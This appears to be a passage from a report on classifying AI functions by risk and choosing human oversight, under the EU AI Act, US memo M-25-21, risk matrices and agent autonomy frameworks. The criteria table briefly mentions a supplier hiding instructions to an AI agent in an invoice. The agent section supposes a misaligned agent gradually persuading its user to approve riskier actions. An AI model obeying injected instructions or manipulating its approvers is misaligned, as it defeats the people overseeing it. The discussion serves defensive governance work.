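| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Articles 14 and 26 are therefore not yet enforceable. The official reason for the delay, that technical standards and national regulators were not ready, is accurate but perhaps incomplete. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

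The exemption for older systems may matter more than the delay. A high-risk system on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption covers the whole type and model, so a vendor can keep selling new copies of an unchanged design. A private employer could buy a 2027 CV-screening tool in 2031 and have none of the high-risk duties. But vendors update such software often, and one significant change ends the exemption, so an inspector should ask for the version history. Public authorities and their providers, however, must comply by August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

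Older copies of the Act have the wrong dates. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the additions and deletions in the text.

The European Commission (2026) describes its draft guidelines as not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Act required guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the Commission did not publish the draft until May and does not appear to have adopted a final version yet.

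### The American test for high-impact AI

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), usually called M-25-21, sets out how federal agencies should manage their own AI. Russell Vought, the budget office's director, issued the memorandum in April 2025, and it replaced one from the Biden administration. It uses a single category, high-impact AI, where the earlier system had several tiers (ML Strategies, 2025).

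AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

- people's privacy, or their civil rights and liberties
- whether a person or organisation can get schooling, a home, a job, credit, insurance or a place on similar programmes
- the ability to obtain critical government services or resources
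- people's health and safety
- public safety or critical infrastructure
- strategic assets, including valuable property and classified information

As in the EU, human oversight does not take a use out of the high-impact category. But human involvement can still affect classification indirectly through the term "principal basis", because an agency can call the AI's output one input among several, as it can under the 2024 national-security framework. The memorandum accepts that AI can be part of a high-impact process without being high-impact itself.

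To make the requirements harder to avoid, the memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include screening job applicants, detecting benefits fraud, diagnosing patients and controlling access to government buildings. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule the official. The agency must also publish a summary of each such determination, where law and policy allow. A use that is not on the list can still be high-impact under the general test.

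The memorandum does not cover AI that is a component of a national security system. Unlike the EU's exclusion, this one depends on the computer system rather than the user's purpose. Under federal law, national security systems include those critical to military or intelligence missions, but that category excludes routine administrative applications such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management. The military departments are covered agencies, so a Pentagon hiring tool on an ordinary office network generally falls under M-25-21, while the same tool on a classified network may not. Intelligence agencies do not have to follow the high-impact rules, though Vought encourages them to.

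### Minimum practices, pilots and waivers

For each high-impact use, an agency must:

1. test the AI before deployment in a way that reflects real-world outcomes
2. complete an impact assessment, with comments from a reviewer who did not help to develop the AI and a signature from the person accepting the risk
3. monitor it for harm and for changes in performance
4. train and assess its operators
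5. provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
6. give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
7. let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate

Agencies had a year, until 3 April 2026, to document that they were doing this. They must safely discontinue any use that does not comply. The American duties have been in force for months, while Europe's equivalent duties are still a year away.

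The memorandum's duty of human oversight is much vaguer than Article 14's. Oversight must be "suitable for high-impact use cases", which leaves agencies with the same problem that "appropriate" causes for weapons. The memorandum does acknowledge that requiring human approval is sometimes the wrong control. If a safety mechanism has to act immediately to prevent harm, waiting for a person is not practicable, and the agency has to find another form of oversight. The second practice is stronger than it looks, because the signature identifies someone who accepted the risk, and that person must have the independent reviewer's objections in front of them when they sign.

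Agencies can avoid the practices in two ways. Pilot projects are exempt if they are small and short, the chief AI officer certifies them, and people can opt in or out where possible, though the agency must still follow the practices where practicable. The chief AI officer can also waive any practice, including human oversight, for a particular application after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power, must recertify each waiver every year and must report it to the budget office within 30 days. The second ground for a waiver needs close scrutiny because an agency could easily treat a backlog as an "unacceptable impediment".

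M-25-21 is an internal government instruction that gives the public no rights, so an applicant rejected by an agency's software can't sue the agency for violating the memorandum. The budget office can change it without Congress, and its predecessor lasted only about a year, so anyone classifying a function should check for later memoranda. The memorandum doesn't cover private American employers, which have to look to discrimination law and state laws on automated decisions.

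### Two frameworks that leave the tiers to the organisation

Many companies describe their AI governance in terms of two other documents. Neither contains a list of high-risk uses.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation describes the context of a system, measures the risks, and decides what to do about them. NIST does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable, so two banks could follow the framework carefully and still rate the same CV-screening tool differently, one as "medium" and the other as "high".

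ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, roles, risk assessments and internal audits. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets it, which is the main practical difference from the NIST framework. The organisation still chooses its own risk criteria within the standard's process, so a certificate is evidence that it follows a procedure for rating AI, but not that it rated a particular function correctly. Certification also does not bring the legal presumption of compliance that the EU attaches to its own harmonised standards.

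Both documents are useful for decisions the law leaves open, such as who approves a rating and when to revisit it. A buyer who receives a vendor's certificate should still ask which criteria the vendor used and how the product scored.

### Four functions under both regimes

For the American column, the user is a federal agency and the software is not part of a national security system.

| Function | EU AI Act | M-25-21 | A change that could alter the result |
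|---|---|---|---|
| CV-screening tool | High-risk | Presumed high-impact | It only puts CVs into one format |
| Invoice checker | Not high-risk | Probably not high-impact | It scores employees' expense claims for signs of cheating |
| Benefits-fraud flag | Probably high-risk | Presumed high-impact | It only checks that forms are complete |
| Meeting summariser | Not high-risk | Not high-impact | It rates candidates from recorded interviews |

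The CV-screening tool is the clearest case. Annex III covers filtering job applications, and ranking people by their suitability for a job is profiling, so no exception can apply. An American agency could try to rebut the presumption by arguing that a recruiter makes the final choice. That argument has some force for the 30 applicants whose CVs the recruiter reads, but the other 470 are rejected on the ranking alone. The memorandum's reference to AI that "silently declines to take an action" covers this type of risk.

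The invoice checker evaluates bills, and Annex III has no entry for paying suppliers, even when the supplier is a self-employed designer who urgently needs the money. Its classification is slightly less certain in the United States, where the general test includes strategic assets and resources, so a checker that controlled payments for something vital might qualify. If the software instead scores employees' expense claims and reports suspicious staff, it monitors their behaviour at work, which Annex III lists. In the United States, the presumed categories include recommending disciplinary action.

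M-25-21 explicitly covers the benefits-fraud flag, but the EU classification takes more interpretation. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The flag appears to fall within this entry, even if an authority argues that its software only chooses which files to check, because a suspicion of fraud is a doubt about eligibility and the next step is often to stop or reclaim the money. The neighbouring entry on credit scoring supports this reading, since it expressly excludes systems for detecting financial fraud and the benefits entry contains no such exception. The software also carries out profiling, because it scores individuals.

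A system that flags benefit claims for investigation falls in the same legal category whether or not a flag suspends payment, but it needs much tighter control if it does. A false flag wastes a few hours of staff time if the authority keeps paying until an investigator has looked at the case, whereas a claimant whose benefit is suspended may miss a rent payment before anyone has read the file.

The two tests can treat the same meeting summariser differently. As sold, it is a general office tool and appears on neither list. Suppose a caseworker uses it to summarise a two-hour hearing about a disability benefit and decides the claim from the summary alone. Under the American test, the summary could well be a principal basis for the decision, which would make this use high-impact whatever purpose the vendor intended. Under the EU Act, the vendor's intended purpose is still note-taking. The agency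 would have to work out whether it has changed that purpose and become a provider, and then whether the summary counts as a preparatory task, but few caseworkers will consider either question before using the tool.

### What a list of uses misses

The obvious objection to Annex III is that it leaves out some uses of AI that can harm people. A bank's system for blocking suspicious card payments can leave a customer stranded abroad, but it is not a listed use. Nor is software that private landlords use to screen tenants, unless it also establishes a credit score. According to the European Commission, a tool that scores the credit of someone who owns an unincorporated business is not evaluating a "natural person" if it uses only business data. Yet the owner is usually liable for the business's debts and could lose a home over them.

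EU lawmakers have partly conceded the point. The omnibus extended a legal power, previously limited to providers of high-risk systems, to process sensitive data for detecting bias. The European Parliament and Council explained that AI systems outside the high-risk category can also cause harm, and gave the example of biased tools for assessing applications for public permits or licences, which can restrict people's rights.

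The usual reply is that a list gives certainty. A developer can check before writing any code whether a product will be subject to the high-risk duties, and a rejected applicant can check the same list afterwards. Under an open test such as "principal basis", the agency that wants to use the software also judges how much the software influences a decision. The Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new law, but only if they fall within the eight existing areas and pose risks at least as great as those of the uses already listed.

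This reply works for the CV-screening tool, but the list provides less certainty than its defenders suggest. The draft guidelines on Annex III alone run to more than 140 pages, much of them about borderline cases and exceptions. Some critics also think the list covers too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the omnibus changed little except the deadlines. Her complaint is compatible with the opposite one, that the list covers too little, because a list can impose heavy duties on a tool with minor effects in a listed area while missing one with serious effects outside it.

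M-25-21 has the better structure because it combines the two methods. Listed uses are presumed high-impact, the general test covers uses missing from the list, and an official who wants an exemption has to give reasons. A company under the EU Act can easily do the same. It would check Annex III first, since that is the law, and then ask of every unlisted function whether its output is a principal basis for a decision that could seriously hurt someone. The second check would catch the card-blocking system, which Annex III does not list. Someone other than the person seeking approval for the project should answer the second question.

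## Rating an AI function by risk and choosing the level of human control

Laws and directives set minimum controls for some AI functions and leave most of the others to the organisation that uses them. The organisation still has to decide whether a function needs a person to approve every output, a person to monitor it and stop it if necessary, or only an occasional audit. Analysts in defence, finance and software security have proposed many methods for deciding this. The methods use similar questions but combine the answers differently, so two sensible methods can lead to different controls for the same function.

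### Ten questions about a function

| Criterion | Test question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | What is the worst credible result of one wrong output? | A wrong drug dose can kill, while a wrong meeting time wastes an hour |
| Reversibility | Can anyone undo the effect before it does harm? | A bank can return a payment, but nobody can un-demolish a house |
| Likelihood of error | How often is the system wrong on cases like these? | A translation tool garbles one sentence in 50 |
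| Number of decisions | How many cases would one fault affect? | A tax program misreads the same form two million times |
| Speed | Does a competent person have time to check first? | A card block at the till leaves less than a second |
| Checkability | What evidence did the system not produce itself? | An invoice has a purchase order, but a "loyalty" score has nothing to compare it with |
| Predictability of the setting | How closely does the setting match the tests? | Engineers tested a vehicle detector in desert, and troops use it in snow |
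| Effects on rights | Could someone lose their liberty, job, home or benefits? | A visa program flags an applicant for refusal |
| Exposure to an adversary | Who gains from fooling the system, and can they reach its inputs? | A supplier hides instructions to an AI agent in a bill |
| Responsibility | Who can stop the system and will answer for it? | A hospital appoints a safety officer for its scan reader |

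**Severity and scale.** The Pentagon's system-safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, has four severity categories. A mishap is "catastrophic" if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. It is "negligible" if nobody misses a day's work and the loss is under $100,000. Definitions like these help raters agree, but this standard puts one death, 300 deaths and a wrecked $10 million aircraft in the same category. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI agents, rates the harm in an action separately from the number of people or systems it affects. Sending a stolen password to a thousand people is as harmful in itself as sending it to one, but larger in scale. The distinction is useful because limiting the number of recipients reduces only the scale.

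**Reversibility.** Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes five criteria for AI in software security and considers reversibility the most important because it "converts an error into a cost". *R-BED* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes: those with no external effect, those that software can reverse automatically, those that take effort or compensation to reverse, and those that nobody can reverse. The organisation then declares the class at which human approval becomes mandatory. Raters should consider practical consequences as well as data, as *AURA-Eval* does. A housing office can restore a deleted benefit record in a minute, but it may not be able to get a tenant's home back if the landlord evicted them in the meantime. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that reversibility depends on the action, not on who authorises it.

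**Likelihood of error** is often the hardest criterion to rate. Under *MIL-STD-882E*, engineers can't use past data to estimate how often a software function will fail, the way they might for a pump. That is too pessimistic for an AI system that handles thousands of similar cases a day, since staff can check a sample and count the mistakes, but it is about right for a system that acts rarely and in unusual conditions. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, 2025) lists poor reliability in unfamiliar environments among the risks of AI-powered weapons, so an error rate from the test range may be far too low for a battlefield.

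**Speed and checkability.** Ghanem compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If an officer has 90 seconds and a proper check takes ten minutes, requiring approval achieves little. Checkability depends on whether there is a test or source independent of the system. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, use a related criterion, the chance of detecting an error before it does harm. Gaube and colleagues point out that the overseer must also be able to recognise the error and have an intervention that works.

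**Rights, adversaries and responsibility.** Kandikatla and Radeljić recommend assessing the effects on fundamental rights before a high-risk system goes into service. Ghanem's criteria include whether an adversary can shape the system's inputs. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe the danger of enemies feeding false sensor data to a targeting tool. The tool's past error rate would then be a poor guide to its future performance. Ghanem also wants an accountable owner who is independent of the team that builds or runs the models. The Pentagon standard requires an appropriate authority to accept each risk formally before anyone is exposed to it. If the risk is serious or high, a representative of the users must also agree.

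Many frameworks also score autonomy, which can make the reasoning circular. A function gets a low rating because a person approves each output, and a manager then cites that rating as a reason to remove the person. *Recursive Governance* (2026), which scores AI agents in finance, has a version of this problem because it counts human review twice. It rates autonomy from 1 to 5 according to human review, and its top impact score also depends partly on the absence of human confirmation. It is better to rate a function as if nobody were checking it, choose the controls, and then rate the remaining risk.

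### Three ways to combine the answers

**A list of uses** assigns each type of function to a class in advance. NASA sorts its software from class A, for spacecraft that carry people, to class F, for general business and IT. Lists are quick to use but can leave out harmful uses, as the EU's list leaves out card blocking. NASA notes that a single project often contains systems in different classes, which is another reason to classify each function separately.

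**A scoring matrix** has one criterion for its rows, another for its columns, and a risk level in each cell. In the Pentagon standard's matrix, a hazard that could kill is "high" risk if it will probably happen during an item's life, "serious" if it is unlikely but possible, and "medium" if it is so improbable that engineers can assume it won't happen.

For software, the standard replaces probability with the degree of control the software has. If a failure could kill and nothing can intervene, developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and conduct in-depth safety tests. If the software merely influences an operator's decision, they can skip the analysis of the design and code. That discount makes sense only if the operator can recognise bad advice. (Slides from a 2023 NDIA defence-industry conference noted that the standard had no guidance on machine learning.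 According to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, safety assessments must now cover hazards from AI and autonomous weapons.)

Kandikatla and Radeljić go a step further and map a matrix to types of human control. One side is how much the system's output influences a decision, and the other is how bad a wrong decision would be. They work three cases:

| Function | Influence | Consequence | Risk | Human control |
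|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending bank loans | High | High | High | A loan officer makes the decision and can pause the system |
| Predicting which students will struggle | High | Medium | Medium-high | A counsellor or teacher reviews each prediction before acting |
| Scheduling patients | Medium | Low | Low to medium | Staff monitor the system and step in when something looks wrong |

This method is easy to follow, but two criteria are not enough. Kandikatla and Radeljić rate scheduling as low in consequence because mistakes are unlikely to harm patients directly. A scheduler that can postpone an urgent cancer scan is a different function and needs a higher rating. Because they also leave out speed, they recommend human confirmation or strict human authority for a car's collision avoidance, though a car that waits for confirmation will often hit the obstacle before the driver responds.

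**Decisive-factor rules** let a single factor determine the risk tier, regardless of the other scores. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, score an AI agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, and a 3 on any of them puts the agent in the highest tier. They argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one. In one of their examples, a decision-support system averages only 1.42 but is high-risk because it uses regulated data.

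That principle works well for irreversible harm to a person but poorly when applied to all twelve dimensions, which include long-term memory and the number of systems an agent can reach. Liu and colleagues rate four of their seven types of agent as high-risk, three as medium-risk and none as low-risk. A programmer's autocomplete tool is in the same tier as an agent that makes payments. They also average each agent's scores, but the average can't affect the tier, because any score of 2 already makes an agent at least medium-risk and an agent with only 1s always averages 1.

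The rule also lets one doubtful score decide the tier. The payments agent gets a 1 for "action authority", the score for systems that only read or advise, although the rubric assigns a 3 to systems that can execute transactions. Changing the 1 to a 3 would raise the average only from 1.25 to 1.42, but it would move the agent to the highest tier. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective, so a second person should check any score that could decide the tier.

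Ghanem's rules use combinations of factors:

- A system may run with no human in the loop only if mistakes do little damage, software can undo them quickly, an independent check exists and adversaries have little access. Removing duplicate security alerts qualifies.
- A person must approve an action if the stakes are high or the action is hard to reverse, and there is time for an informed review. Merging code that handles logins is an example.
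- The system may only advise if nobody can check its output independently and either the stakes or the exposure to adversaries are high.
- People always decide whether to change the system's limits, replace a model or disable a control.

These rules handle speed and checkability much better than a matrix does, but one needs changing before anyone applies them to weapons. Read literally, it lets a supervised system act by itself whenever a decision is urgent and an independent check exists, even if the action is deadly and irreversible. Ghanem elsewhere limits this level to reversible actions with bounded consequences, and the rule should include that limit.

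*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) sets a stricter rule for harm that is irreversible and worse than the organisation will tolerate. A barrier must prevent such harm, because detecting it afterwards is no help. Either the agent never has permission to take the action that could cause the harm, or that action goes through a separate process with its own authorisation. For example, an agent could prepare foreign transfers without having the password to send them.

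The three methods work best together. Whoever classifies the functions can check the lists first, because they include the legal prohibitions, then apply a few decisive-factor rules, and use a matrix or an estimate for the remaining functions. The most important rule is that a function capable of serious, irreversible harm to a person goes in a high tier even if its other scores are excellent.

### Why multiplying scores misleads

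Many organisations number the rows and columns of a matrix from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores. These numbers are ordinal, which means they show the order of the levels but not the distance between them, so a 4 does not necessarily represent twice as much as a 2.

Two invented functions show what can go wrong:

| Function | Likelihood score | Severity score | Product | Expected harm per decision |
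|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expense checker | 4 (1 error in 100) | 2 ($1,000) | 8 | $10 |
| Dam-gate controller | 1 (1 error in 100,000) | 5 ($10 million) | 5 | $100 |

The expense checker has the higher score, but the dam controller's expected harm per decision is ten times as great. An error with a severity of 5 is 10,000 times as harmful as one with a severity of 2, but multiplying by the severity rating makes its score only two and a half times as high.

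Cox's mathematical analysis in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for instance less than 10%. A matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. When frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, using a matrix can be worse than deciding at random. An organisation that uses AI for both office work and combat probably has this pattern, with many minor mistakes in office work and a few severe ones in combat.

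The arithmetic can also change how risks are ranked. A brief from SPE, the petroleum engineers' society, warns that rankings can reverse depending on whether high or low numbers stand for high risk. Adding the likelihood and consequence scores can rank risks differently from multiplying them, although *What's right with risk matrices?* (Talbot, 2017), which adds them, says that multiplying would give the same functional results. For example, a likelihood of 1 and a consequence of 5 have a higher sum than a likelihood of 2 and a consequence of 3, but a lower product.

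Talbot nonetheless makes the best case for keeping matrices. He accepts Cox's points but thinks most of the flaws matter only when people use a matrix by itself, which he says is rare. A matrix is meant to rank risks roughly and support a good discussion, so it hardly matters whether a risk is third or fourth on the list. In a later reply, Talbot compares the criticism to a laboratory test of a drug's lethal dose, which does not reflect how people take the drug. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* likewise describes matrices as useful for drawing senior managers' attention to the main risks without swamping managers in detail.

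This is a fair defence of using matrices to run a meeting, but not to choose controls. In Talbot's own example, a leaking pipe in an office kitchen gets a low rating because a fall there would probably cause only a minor injury, yet the organisation should still fix it because a plumber is cheap. The right control depends on its cost and how much harm it prevents, and the rating includes neither. Cox and Talbot disagree less than their titles suggest, since Cox recommends using matrices cautiously rather than abandoning them. A matrix can sort fifty functions into a rough order in an afternoon, provided nobody multiplies the scores or treats the colour of a cell as a decision. The Pentagon standard uses letters for probability, which removes the temptation to multiply.

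### Estimating the harm that reviewers miss

Critics of matrices generally prefer real quantities. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for fully quantitative assessment, with ranges of values and probability distributions. A classifier can get much of the benefit from one line of arithmetic:

**expected uncaught harm = decisions × error rate × share of errors missed × harm per error**

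*Defining AI Agents* (2026) defines an agent's risk as the probability of a violation times its expected severity. The formula above adds the number of decisions and the performance of the human reviewers. Here it is for two invented cases, with invented numbers:

| | Invoice agent | Targeting aid |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions a day | 10,000 | 100 |
| Error rate | 0.5% | 2% |
| Errors a day | 50 | 2 |
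| Share of errors that reviewers miss | 40% | 40% |
| Uncaught errors a day | 20 | 0.8 |
| Harm per uncaught error | $200 | One wrong target |
| Expected uncaught harm a day | $4,000 | 0.8 wrong targets |

The invoice agent lets through 25 times as many errors, but the company can put a price on them and recover some of the money. The targeting aid leaves about four wrong targets every five days. Some of those may be empty buildings and others may be full of people, and a single average would hide that crucial difference. It is better to report the number of wrong targets than to convert it into dollars and compare it with the invoice errors.

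Under the formula, halving the error rate helps as much as raising the catch rate from 60% to 80%. Capping each payment reduces the harm per error without adding work for reviewers. For the targeting aid, the number of decisions may be the largest danger. If the aid halves the error rate per target but lets the headquarters nominate five times as many targets, the number of wrong nominations still rises by 150%.

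The multiplication is valid only if reviewers catch the AI's mistakes as often as they caught the mistakes in the test that measured their catch rate. Ghanem gives two reasons why they may not. Some cases are hard for everyone, so the AI and the reviewer tend to fail on the same ones. A reviewer who sees the AI's answer before forming a view is also more likely to repeat its mistake. Ghanem proposes dividing the rate at which reviewers miss the AI's own errors by the rate at which they miss errors that someone planted independently. A ratio of 1 means that the AI and the reviewer fail independently.

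Suppose the 40% miss rate was measured on planted errors, and reviewers miss the AI's own errors 1.5 times as often. They then miss 60% of the AI's own errors. The invoice agent's daily loss rises from $4,000 to $6,000, and the number of wrong targets that reviewers of the targeting aid miss rises from 0.8 to 1.2 a day.

An average also doesn't show whether errors cluster. An average of twenty missed errors a day might come from twenty unrelated slips each day, or from weeks with no errors and then hundreds in an afternoon after a faulty update. The second pattern calls for a stop button and a daily spending limit, which would do little about scattered slips.

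### When there is too much to review

The 60% catch rate in the invoice case applies only if someone looks at every invoice. At 30 seconds each, checking 10,000 invoices a day takes about 83 hours. That is more than ten people working eight-hour days without a break, so full review may be impossible for a company with a small accounts team.

With only two reviewers, the team could check 1,920 invoices a day. If it chose them at random, it would catch about six of the 50 errors, and the other 44 would cost about $8,800. It could do much better by checking the invoices where mistakes are most likely or most expensive, such as large bills, new suppliers and changed bank details. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends this kind of layering, in which people approve individual decisions that exceed a set value or affect vulnerable people, and monitor the rest more lightly.

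Ghanem argues that, at high volume, having people approve every action catches less in practice than setting firm limits on the system and auditing a sample of its actions. This is plausible when reviewers are tired, but a random 2% sample of the invoices would contain only about one error a day, so an audit would miss most individual mistakes. It is useful for finding faults that repeat, such as a currency that the agent always misreads. Even then, if the error rate doubled, the auditors would see about two errors a day instead of one, and might need a week or more to be sure of the change.

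The targeting aid's workload is much easier to manage. Checking each of the 100 daily nominations for half an hour takes 50 working hours a day, which seven people could cover. A headquarters that says it has no time to check targets properly may have assigned too few people.

### Matching controls to risk

The table below suggests a control for each level of risk. Legal requirements come first and can only make the control stricter.

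| Tier | When it fits | Human control | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Serious, irreversible harm is possible, and people lack the time or evidence to check | No use | Choosing people to attack from their phone records alone |
| 4 | Serious, irreversible harm is possible, and people can check | Prior approval by two people who check separately | Nominating buildings as targets |
| 3 | Harm is significant or costly to reverse, and people can check | Prior approval by one person | Paying a large bill to a new supplier |
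| 2 | Each error does limited harm, but errors can build up quickly | Live supervision with a stop, within preset limits | Blocking suspicious card payments |
| 1 | Errors are cheap and easy to reverse | Sampling and later review | Paying small bills to regular suppliers |

Some defensive functions, such as a warship's gun that fires at incoming missiles, need an exception to tier 5. The exception should apply only when waiting would probably cause more harm than a mistake, and it should require live supervision and tight limits set in advance.

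The targeting aid belongs in tier 4, but that doesn't make it acceptable to use. If a second reviewer also caught 60% of the errors that reached them, independently of the first, 0.32 wrong targets a day would remain, or roughly one every three days. The real rate would probably be higher because both reviewers would find the same cases difficult. The headquarters would have to compare that rate with the record of its existing process, and might reasonably refuse to use the aid until the error rate fell.

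Human approval is also a weaker safeguard than its place in the upper tiers suggests. The Pentagon standard ranks ways of reducing risk from most to least effective: remove the hazard by design, change the design to reduce it, add engineered safety features, add warnings, and rely on procedures and training. Most human review belongs in the last group, which the standard advises against relying on alone for hazards that could kill or seriously injure. A targeting aid should therefore have a current no-strike list that it can't override, in addition to careful review by two officers.

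*R-BED* counts a reviewer as a control only if they can block or reverse the action. Even then, it gives credit only when tests with planted errors, at a realistic workload, show that the oversight works.

Safety work begins with assigning a tier. Whitford (2015), in *Software Safety Functionality Hazard Assessment*, complained that weapons programmes often stop analysing software safety once they have assigned a rating, and then only label and test the safety requirements. He wanted them to examine the points where software makes a dangerous decision, such as whether a radar track is friendly.

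### When to classify again

A rating applies to the function as it was when somebody rated it. The following changes should trigger a new one:

- **The system changes.** Developers replace or retrain the model, or give it new tools or data. Liu and colleagues count new integrations and wider access to data as triggers, and Ghanem would measure the overlap between the AI's errors and the checker's again after every model update.
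- **The use changes.** New users, a new mission or a new place can make old test results irrelevant.
- **The workload changes.** If the invoice agent goes from 10,000 to 30,000 bills a day with the same reviewers, the share of errors they miss will rise along with the number of errors.
- **Something goes wrong.** Under *MIL-STD-882E*, if accident reports or users' experience show that a risk is higher than people thought, the responsible authority must formally accept the revised risk.
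- **The threat or the law changes.** Someone finds a new way to fool the system, or a legislature adds the function to a list.

Ratings should also have a time limit, since small changes can add up without any one of them seeming important. A U.S. Air Force supplement for one of its test complexes requires staff to review low-risk hazards every three years, or sooner if they modify the system. That is far too long for an AI function whose model may change every few months, and one year would be a more sensible maximum.

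The same supplement shows why an organisation that takes over a system should not copy another organisation's risk rating. The supplement merges the Pentagon standard's "medium" and "low" levels into a single "low", so a hazard that could kill someone but almost certainly won't is a medium risk under the standard and a low risk at the test complex.

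## Deciding when a company's AI agents need human approval

Suppose a factory manager tells an AI agent to restock the workshop for January and spend no more than $20,000. The agent takes 410 actions to carry out this one instruction. It reads the stock levels of 120 items, looks up 240 catalogue prices, asks suppliers for 30 quotes and places 20 orders.

Oversight of a single output, such as a loan decision or a list of targets, puts a person between the output and its effect, which is hard to do 410 times. An agent's actions also depend on each other. If it reads "boxes of 100" as single bolts early on, every later quote and order for bolts will be wrong, though each will look consistent with the ones before it. Actions that are reasonable separately can add up to something nobody wanted, such as 25 orders of $900 on a budget of $20,000. The manager can't approve the whole sequence beforehand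 either, because the agent works out many of its steps as suppliers reply.

### Five choices, in order

The company has five choices to make. The order matters because each choice leaves less for the later ones to deal with.

1. Decide what the agent may reach: which programs, data, accounts and money. An agent without the password to the bank account can't empty it.
2. Decide which of the remaining actions need an approval point, where the agent must stop until a person consents. The usual risk criteria, such as severity and reversibility, apply here to each kind of action, not to the agent as a whole.
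3. Decide who approves. That person needs the authority to spend the money and enough knowledge to recognise a bad purchase, so it may not be the manager who gave the instruction.
4. Decide what to log, and keep the log where the agent can't edit it.
5. Decide how to stop the agent and undo what it has done. A stop button prevents the next order but does not cancel the last one.

The first two choices are easy to confuse. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates whether an agent may take part in an action from how independently it may act. At the paper's lowest level, an agent can only observe. At higher levels, it can propose actions, then act after human approval or an equivalent outside confirmation, then act alone within set limits. At the top level, it can also delegate its authority to other agents. Companies should watch for delegation,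 because if the purchasing agent hands some of its orders to a second agent, the second one needs the same spending limits, and the two must share one budget.

### Five levels, defined by what the user does

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Their five levels are five roles for the user. To illustrate them, they give the same agent the same tools and the same request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States:

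| Level | User's role | How the work goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user does the research, and the agent suggests searches and summarises on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | They share the plan and the tasks, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and seeks the user's views, and the user can pause it but perhaps not take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent stops only for obstacles, logins and consequential actions |
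| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can read the logs or switch it off |

The agent is equally capable in every row, so the developer chooses its autonomy level; technical progress doesn't determine it. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from "agency", which depends on the tools an agent has. An agent that runs calculations all day unsupervised has high autonomy, but it can do little damage if its only tool is a calculator.

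A level is therefore not a risk rating. Liu and colleagues, who use the same scale in their risk framework, want stricter governance at higher levels. This is reasonable as a rule of thumb for agents with similar access, but a level 2 agent that can edit the payroll needs more control than the level 5 calculator. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a level 5 agent can earn money by itself, while a level 4 agent can do so only after a user clicks "approve". The level 4 agent would look safer in a safety test without a user, but in practice the risks are similar if the user simply clicks.

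Most business agents would probably sit at level 4, where Feng and colleagues leave the hardest questions open. Users may stop reading what they approve. A misaligned agent, one whose objective conflicts with its user's, could then gradually persuade the user to approve riskier actions. An agent may also fail to recognise that an action is consequential, and so not stop for approval.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or the environment it runs in. This would suit a product that changes once a year, but a company that adds a tool every week would have to wait for a new certificate each time.

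### Singapore's framework

Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI at the World Economic Forum on 22 January 2026. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) calls it the world's first governance framework specifically for AI agents. The framework covers agents that an organisation builds or buys. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

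*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), sets out four areas of work for organisations. They should choose suitable uses and limit each agent's autonomy, tools and data. They should define "significant checkpoints" at which a human must approve. They should add technical controls, such as baseline tests and a list of the services an agent may use. Finally, they should inform and train the agent's users. The ministry gives payments and changes to a customer database as examples of actions that can go wrong. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has been reliable in the past, so the danger may grow as the agent improves.

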